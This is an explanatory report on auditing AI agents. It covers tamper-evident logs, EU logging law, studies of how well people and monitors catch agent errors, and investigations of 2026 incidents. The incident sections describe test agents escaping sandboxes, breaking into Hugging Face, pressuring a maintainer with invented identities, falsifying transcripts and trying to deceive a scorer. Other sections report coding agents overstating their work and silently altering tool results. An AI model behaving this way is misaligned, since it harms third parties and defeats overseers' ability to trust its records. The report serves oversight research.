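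To join these records, the services need to include a common reference, such as the run number, in every request. A draft on audit architecture posted with the IETF proposes that services pass such context to one another so that an auditor can link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. Another draft posted there proposes a common format into which software could translate different agents' records.

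Sharif requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. If two clocks are 100 milliseconds apart, two actions 50 milliseconds apart can appear in the wrong order, and an investigator might mistake the effect for the cause. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, Sharif also requires a separate log session for each one. The parent session records a reference to each of the others, and investigators can use these references to line up the clocks.

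In March 2026, Partnership on AI, Splunk and the research centre CSET told NIST, in comments on agent security, that standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Participants in NIST's earlier monitoring workshops had also complained that logs were scattered over many machines. The IETF has at least four drafts on recording what agents do, and if companies adopt different ones, auditors will still have to translate between them.

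### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes to its entries. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing the text slightly almost always gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the text is one line or a whole book.

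The log stores a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the content of entry i, h_i is its hash, and H is the hash function. Because each hash depends on the one before it, the entries form a chain.

SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function. H(h, r) is the last three digits of 37h + 91r, and the chain starts with h_0 = 0. To keep the arithmetic short, r is only the number in the entry, though a real log would hash the entire entry.

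| Entry | r | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Found 40 inactive customers | 40 | 37 × 0 + 91 × 40 = 3,640 | 640 |
| 2. Deleted 40 customer records | 40 | 37 × 640 + 91 × 40 = 27,320 | 320 |
| 3. Emailed 1 report to the manager | 1 | 37 × 320 + 91 × 1 = 11,931 | 931 |

Suppose ten of the deletions were wrong, and someone hides them by changing entry 2 to "Deleted 30 customer records". A checker recalculates the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives 640. Entry 2 now gives 37 × 640 + 91 × 30 = 26,410, so its hash should be 410. The log has 320, so the check fails at entry 2.

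The person might also replace the stored 320 with 410. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 gives 37 × 410 + 91 × 1 = 15,261, so its hash should be 261. The log has 931, so the check fails at entry 3.

To hide the change, the person has to replace the last hash too. The resulting chain, 640, 410, 261, is consistent, so a checker with nothing to compare it with would accept it. A longer log offers little more protection, because a computer can recalculate thousands of hashes in well under a second. But if an auditor outside the company already has a copy of the original final hash, 931, the auditor can detect the forgery because the new chain ends in 261.

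The toy function has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find a false entry with the same hash as the true one. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible hashes, and its designers intended to make such a search infeasible.

In Sharif's format, each entry instead stores the hash of the whole previous entry, so a change to entry 2 shows up at entry 3. The last entry has no entry after it, so it is unprotected unless the recorder signs it or sends a copy elsewhere. The format also puts each entry into a standard form before hashing, because otherwise a harmless change, such as a different order of fields, would look like tampering. By the draft's estimate, hashing and signing take about two milliseconds per entry, so speed should rarely be a reason to omit them.

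### What an intact chain cannot prove

An intact chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, so it can't be used to measure the coverage of oversight. If the agent deleted five more customers through a direct connection that the recorder didn't monitor, the log would have no entries for those deletions, and the check would still pass because no existing entry had been changed.

Someone can also delete entries from the end of the log. Without entry 3, the remaining hashes 640 and 320 still form a valid chain. Sharif's format has a closing entry, which can include the number of entries in the session, so a log without one looks suspicious. But a crash can also leave a log without a closing entry, and the draft recommends that monitoring software add one when this happens. An investigator would need other evidence to tell a crash from deliberate deletion.

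The chain also does not show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The entry "Deleted 40 customer records" gets a valid hash even if the database deleted only 38. The example log in *Agent Audit Trail* contains a false entry of this kind, apparently by accident. It records a payment agent's request to check a sanctions list and is labelled as written before the check ran, but it also gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. None of the validation checks listed in the draft would catch this contradiction.

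An accurate log entry can also fail to show that an agent was hijacked. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reports on guidance that warns of hijacked AI agents with too many permissions. Such an agent could approve payments or copy sensitive data and still look legitimate in the log, because each entry would show a known agent doing something it was allowed to do.

As the forged chain in the example shows, someone who controls the whole log can replace it. Digital signatures make this harder. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so a forger without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for false entries.

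The protection therefore depends on who has the key. Sharif's basic procedure uses the agent's own key, so anyone who takes over the agent and its key can sign a false history. Sharif's draft recommends that a separate recorder use its own key. In a rival draft, IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs every entry. The agent never has the operator's key, so it can't forge an entry, but the operator still could.

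An outside copy deals with that problem if the operator can't change it. The company can send the latest hash to an auditor or to a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs a hash together with the time. Sharif also suggests keeping a second log that the recorder can add to but nobody can edit, run by someone other than the agent's operator. The two logs should be compared regularly, for instance hourly or daily. The interval matters because if the auditor receives a hash only at midnight, a dishonest operator has until then to rewrite the day's entries.

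### The privacy cost of detail

Storage is unlikely to limit how much a company records. By Sharif's estimates, an entry takes up at most about 2,000 bytes. If a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and each action produces two entries, the record would grow by about 3 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Personal data is a bigger obstacle. To be useful to an investigator, the entry for the clean-up should identify the 40 customers. But if the company deleted their records because it no longer had a legal reason to keep them, a log that names them retains some of the data it meant to delete. Detailed logs can also contain secrets. NIST notes that API keys and tokens often end up in logs in readable form, so someone who obtains the log may also gain access to the systems it describes.

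Sharif's answer is to log hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. If the company needs the originals, it stores them in a separate system with restricted access. An investigator who has the original command can confirm that it matches the log. Without it, the investigator has only a 64-character hash and can't tell which customers the agent deleted. The log is therefore good for detecting changes but not much use for reviewing the agent's work.

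Hashing also protects short or predictable data badly, because someone can guess the content, hash the guess and compare the results. If only a six-digit customer number varies in the agent's command, there are a million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds. The draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original content, but elsewhere it says that entries can contain personal data "even in hashed form".

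If a company removes an entry because someone has a right to have their data erased, it breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is for the company to destroy the entry's content but leave a "tombstone" in its place, which keeps the entry's time, its original hash and a note of the reason for the erasure. The next entry still refers to that hash, so checking software can accept the gap.

This creates a new way to hide an action. A dishonest employee could replace the entry that records a wrong deletion with a tombstone that gives data protection as the reason, and the chain would still pass verification. The tombstone shows that an entry existed, but its other details could be false because the next entry's hash covers only the original entry. A company that uses tombstones would need to restrict who can create them and have someone else keep a record of each erasure request.

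### What European law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs are intended for identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system in operation.

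The European Union postponed Article 12 along with the rules on human oversight, so both apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 sets no list of fields, no format and no requirement for tamper evidence. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera. Those logs must include at least:

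- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Other articles set how long logs must be kept. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26 requires deployers to keep them for at least six months.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs will not be enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. Such logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who had which role, what a person delegated, or whether anyone exercised oversight. This is an argument about how the law should be interpreted, and no court or regulator has had to decide it yet. The argument fits the case of the missing guarantee, where even a complete list of database commands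 would not show what the manager meant by "outdated".

*Agent Audit Trail* is presented as a way to comply with Article 12, but it misdescribes the law in several places. The version of 19 August 2026 still says the requirement takes effect on 2 August 2026, although the postponement had become law in July. It also says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards and sets the six-month minimum, but Article 12 contains neither rule. Its compliance checklist presents the extra requirements for biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system.

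The checklist also suggests recording a hash of the matched input data to meet the requirement to record that data. A company that kept only the hash of a face image would probably not comply, because Article 12 requires the input data itself. The draft recommends using a pseudonym or job title for any person involved, but the article requires the people who verified a match to be identified. Companies would have to keep that information somewhere, with the privacy risks that the recommendation is meant to avoid.

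The draft has no official standing. The IETF's page for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual draft in none of the IETF's publication streams. The August version's file name still includes Sharif's name, whereas file names of drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally start with "draft-ietf". It will expire on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it or a working group adopts it.

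## Whether people can find errors in the record

Even a complete, tamper-evident log is useful only if someone can find the mistakes in it. Few experiments have tested whether people can, and most have been small. In one of the most direct tests, a new display made reviewers faster and more confident, but they caught no more errors.

### What a reviewer has to work out

Suppose a parent asks a web-browsing agent how much her family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. There are two adults and two children, aged five and two, and they plan to visit four times in a year. The agent returns a single figure and a long trace. To check the figure, she has to:

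1. **Recover the requirements.** The answer must cover four people and four visits, with the right price for each age.
2. **Find the decisions that matter.** Most of the trace is page loads and scrolling. Somewhere in it, the agent may have picked a ticket date, assumed that the family lives outside Washington State, or guessed a price.
3. **Compare those decisions with evidence.** She looks for a screenshot of the price list and checks that it shows the price the agent used.
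4. **Judge the result.** A guessed child price may not matter if the passes are far cheaper anyway.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, the first of which used this task. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

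### Errors that people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result:

- **Adding a pizza to an online order:** 1 of 9 wrong
- **Listing a website's tuna appetisers:** 5 of 10 wrong
- **Comparing aquarium tickets and passes:** 10 of 12 wrong

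In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two.

Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another received five of the six tuna recipes and decided five was enough. Settling for five may be sensible, so researchers can't always count an accepted flaw as a missed error.

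Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, but this study had no other display for comparison. It also didn't measure confidence or review time.

### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

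Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
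| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the price page without showing that it used the wrong price. The Specification drew attention to the outcome, but some participants had trouble connecting it to what the agent had done, and they went back to the original trace more often.

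Each display came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. The researchers didn't collect confidence ratings in this study.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study tested a single new interface built around the Specification. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching step in the trace and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot.

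Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with a copy of the original display and four with the new one. Half of the runs had produced wrong answers. Participants could search the web freely, got a reminder after five minutes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
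| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

(The counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.)

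Participants detected errors at the same rate with both displays. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected no correct answers, whereas they rejected two with the original.

People's confidence also became less useful for finding the errors they had missed. With the original display, they were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display the difference disappeared, and a second reviewer would have received few of the missed errors.

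These figures are uncertain because the study was small. The researchers express each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Accuracy rose by 0.18, with a plausible range of −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have helped or harmed accuracy. When people missed an error, their confidence rose by 0.85, with a range of 0.01 to 1.88. Even the time saved when they caught an error might be due to chance.

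The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick for that requirement. A commercial product would have to generate the ticks automatically, which could add further errors.

Speed and confidence are therefore poor measures of oversight on their own, because a reviewer who accepts every answer without reading it is fast and may feel completely sure. Planted errors give a more direct measure, as they do for approval requests. *EduPanel* (2026) used them to test experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

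### Where displays did improve accuracy

A better display can help reviewers answer narrower questions more accurately. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from traces, half with the diagram and half with an ordinary text log. With the diagram, accuracy was 95% and the average time was 44 seconds, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

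But someone answering a multiple-choice question knows what to look for and can see the possible answers. The parent checking the aquarium figure has neither advantage and doesn't know whether there is an error.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when the other side doesn't respond. The assistant cited passages from the case documents. With its help, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by about a quarter. Confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be chance. The reviewers had a fixed list of requirements and a limited number of documents, whereas the parent in the aquarium task would have to work out some of the requirements herself, and the evidence could be anywhere on the web.

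### How AgentMonBench tests software reviewers

Another approach is to have an AI model read the record first and tell the person which decisions to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test for such monitors called AgentMonBench. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software development:

- **SpecGAP (omitted requirements).** The researchers took software projects with detailed descriptions and deleted a few requirements from each description, 484 in total. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer covers. In the paper's illustration, the missing rule says how to score unanswered questions.
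- **SilentSwap (silent substitutions).** The description stays the same, but the code of each project contains five changed behaviours. For example, a program might accept answers with a similar meaning when the description requires an exact match. The project's existing tests still pass. For each change, an additional test passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, which confirms that the behaviour really is different.
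- **FeedbackTrace (user feedback).** These are real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The record stops just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

AI models helped draft the answer key. Two people then checked it independently and agreed on 92% to 94% of the items. FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed, so it leaves out the errors that users missed, which may be the most dangerous kind.

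Sun and colleagues also propose a way to arrange the record, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). For a trace, it works like this:

1. Software divides the trace into small pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's text or a tool call with its result. Each piece keeps a label showing where it came from.
2. The software groups pieces that belong to the same activity: what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported.
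3. It groups these activities into tasks and links tasks that follow or refer to one another.
4. The monitor reads the result alongside the user's requirements and cites the pieces that support its finding.

The first three steps follow fixed rules and use no AI model, so they can't add events that didn't happen. The monitor can still misinterpret its input. For code, the software groups pieces by function and links functions that call or pass data to each other.

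The researchers tested eight AI models as monitors. They compared EBG with the unarranged material and, for the two parts based on code, also with RepoGraph, an existing way of mapping a software project. The table shows the published scores averaged over the eight models, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Part | What the monitor has to do | Scored by | Unarranged | RepoGraph | EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
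| SpecGAP | Find the code for the deleted requirements | Fixed rules | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SpecGAP | Identify the deleted requirements | AI judges | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | Find the altered lines | Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the changes | AI judges | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | Fixed rules | 0.51 | – | 0.56 |
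| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision | AI judges | 0.42 | – | 0.47 |

All of these scores are automated. People checked the answer key, but nobody measured whether a person who reads the monitor's findings catches more errors.

In SilentSwap, EBG helped monitors find the altered code much more than it helped them explain the changes. Sun and colleagues looked more closely at the failures of three models. In FeedbackTrace, the model had the necessary evidence every time it failed. The people in the third Magentic-UI study also had the whole trace and access to the web, but still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

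A separate test measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. With EBG, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. Without EBG, it flagged 46% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84% even with EBG, so its flags did little to distinguish the two groups. If one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, only about a quarter of GLM-5.3's flags with EBG would be right.

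### One changed method in three displays

Sun and colleagues also connected EBG to Codex and ran five research tasks with and without EBG. One task shows how an agent can report success after changing the method it was supposed to use.

The agent's task was to compare a refined search method with saved results from random search on 24 problems, with 80 attempts at each. A lower average score was better. The software behind the saved results had given each problem its own sequence of random numbers. During the new run, the usual way of running the program failed with a Windows permission error, so the agent switched to a fallback that used one sequence for all 24 problems. The numbers for the second problem therefore depended on how many the first had used.

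Without EBG, the agent reported that the average had improved from 42.6 to 30.6. It mentioned the fallback and stated that it had used the same configuration and seed (the number from which a random sequence starts). It did not mention that the fallback changed the random numbers for each problem. A reviewer could meet this run in three forms:

| Display | What it would show | What the reviewer could learn |
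|---|---|---|
| Summary | The two averages, the fallback and the "same seed" statement | The agent reports an improvement, and the comparison looks fair |
| Full trace | Also the permission error, the commands and the code that the agent opened | The method changed, if she compares the fallback with the original code and knows that one seed can produce different sequences |
| Linked evidence | The requested comparison, the "same seed" statement, and the lines that set the random numbers in both versions, side by side | The two runs used random numbers differently, though not whether this affected the result |

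With EBG, the agent found the change, restored the separate sequences and ran the comparison again. The new average was 28.6, so the refined method still performed better. The original conclusion had been right, but a reviewer would have needed the second run to know that, because none of the three displays showed it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports that agents wrote about their work in real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

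Links to evidence can mislead too. In one of these sessions, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested an older version without the fix. A reviewer who followed a link to the check would have seen a pass, and would have had to compare version numbers to find the problem.

Software can do some of this comparison. The researchers built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they just asked the same AI model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers scored both methods against their own labels.

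### Why written reasoning may be incomplete

The reasoning text in a trace may leave out something that influenced the model's action.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested this by giving eight AI models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. In one trace, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, but the model used 6 in its next piece of reasoning, with no comment and no second calculation. The final answer was correct, but a reader can't tell from the trace where the 6 came from.

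Claude Opus 4.8 silently replaced the wrong result in 57% of the cases where the researchers could tell what had happened. Across the eight models, the share ranged from 10% to 85%. These figures are upper limits for models that don't show all of their reasoning, because they may have noted the error in the hidden part. The researchers identified the silent cases with a keyword search, so the figures are also approximate.

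Silent correction could make a reviewer too optimistic about an agent. In a chemistry version of the test, five models looked up values they could not calculate themselves. When the lookup returned a wrong value, they used it in 681 of 702 cases. Success in arithmetic was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would catch a bad value elsewhere.

People also struggled to interpret these traces. Two annotators independently labelled 40 arithmetic traces, marking among other things whether the model had really verified a result. Their agreement on that question was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

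Other experiments put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A long calculation written out in full is therefore probably better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a one-line reason for choosing a supplier.

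A more reliable way to find the cause of an action is to change the suspected cause and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*, sampling 30 responses to each prompt. In one case, a model whose prompt included a rule to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name for a tool call. When the researchers removed the rule, the model reported that the file was missing. A reviewer who saw only the tool call could easily have blamed the invented name on carelessness.

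Karvonen and colleagues ran their main tests on models with written reasoning turned off. When they tried reasoning models, they still found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the reasoning. An investigation costs about one to two dollars, so a company could afford to run one for any serious error. But the investigator needs the original prompt and access to the same model, and any live systems the agent was working on may have changed since the error.

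## What investigators could establish after incidents

In July 2026, agents that AISI and OpenAI were testing acted against real people and organisations, and an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police department. Investigators had to reconstruct what had happened from logs and traces, so these incidents show what this kind of review can recover.

A year earlier, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had warned that public databases of AI incidents were little help in finding causes. Developers contribute to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning text. Draft European guidance called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but didn't explain how to do it or what information to use. The 2026 investigators had far more information than these databases provided.

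### AISI's cyber tests

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

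The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

That hour covers only the response to the alert. An action on the first day could have gone unnoticed for about three days, because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. The alert also depended on the agent choosing an unusual network, and the same activity over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it.

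The alert led staff to one run. To find the others, AISI scanned the full set of transcripts with software and had experts analyse them. AISI's summary doesn't include an estimate of how many bad actions such a scan would miss. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole cause. According to Out-Law News, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards.

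Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the technical report as saying that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". The qualification is needed because AISI's records cover what its agents sent but not everything the recipients did with it. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

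### Why AISI could not settle what the agent believed

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. It described the evidence as mixed and the analysis as unfinished. (An agent "believes" something, in this sense, if its text and actions fit that assumption better than the alternative.)

AISI had given the agent a simulated network to attack and a working connection to the real internet. When someone publicly challenged its pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It could have done this whether it knew a real person might stop it or took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, so its actions do little to show which it believed. Its reasoning text may not show this either, because models can leave out what influenced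 them.

Investigators could rerun the task with one detail changed, such as a statement that every website is real, and compare how often the agent attacks. To do this safely, they would need a convincing imitation of the internet, which the agent might recognise as fake. Even a clear result would show how the model tends to respond without establishing what it assumed during the July run.

The instructions partly explain some earlier incidents at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that Claude was told during a test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Investigators therefore know that Claude was told something false about its situation, but not how much it relied on that statement.

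AISI said it planned for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent review. The two were still working out the review's scope when AISI published its account.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They got around this through a shared store of software packages, which they also used as a message board. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The last column shows the number of days from each date to 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

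| Date | Event | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package store | 15 |
| 8 July | With the store rebuilt and testing resumed, agents reach the internet again | 12 |
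| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production servers | 9 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags agents' activity in its own systems | 1 |

Hugging Face stopped the intruders about two days after they entered its servers, while OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were involved. While investigating the 19 July alert, which concerned separate activity, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

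Faster alerts would not have been enough on 27 June, however, because people who could have stopped the run already knew about part of the problem and let it continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the significance of the message board.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test because OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like, and it gives no false alarm rate with the estimate. OpenAI also now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitoring. It would probably have stopped the run if the alert of 27 June had counted as serious.

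### The records METR had

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises at the company's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their two main sources: a copy of the main message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

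By the end of their first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

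OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. (One untraced author in 100 is also compatible with a true share of only about 95%.)

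The larger set changed the findings because it revealed that agents had falsified some of their records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries where the recorded command or result was not the real one. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler falsification, and their search had missed at least one known case.

Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, in a report published the same day, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither report shows that they do.

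The message board may not have been secure either, because agents had administrator access to its host system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had looked up the time, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact times as a check. A reliable timestamp on each log entry would have made these estimates unnecessary.

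### How the investigators inferred motives

A motive here is a reason for an action that appears in an agent's reasoning text. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every reason it found, so an agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the software that scored the test | 97 |
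| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The model labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

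The investigators' conclusion differs from the usual account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents' aim as stealing solutions, and OpenAI's report does much the same. The agents' behaviour supports the investigators' conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task in the test, but they held these answers back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

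OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, which is hard to explain unless they assumed it did. Agents that assumed there was no check would have acted differently, so investigators could infer what these agents believed. AISI had no comparable evidence.

There is also clear evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to, so a company can't rely on agents to report one another.

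The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and the investigators found no sign that the agents had doctored their reasoning text to fool it. That makes the text more credible evidence of the agents' motives, though it may be incomplete.

OpenAI also compared the tasks that agents discussed on the board with the test as a whole, which doesn't rely on the reasons agents gave. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This supports the view that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and the comparison can't separate the two.

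### Limits on the investigation

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens, or fragments of words, so the three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model produced more than a thousand pages. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

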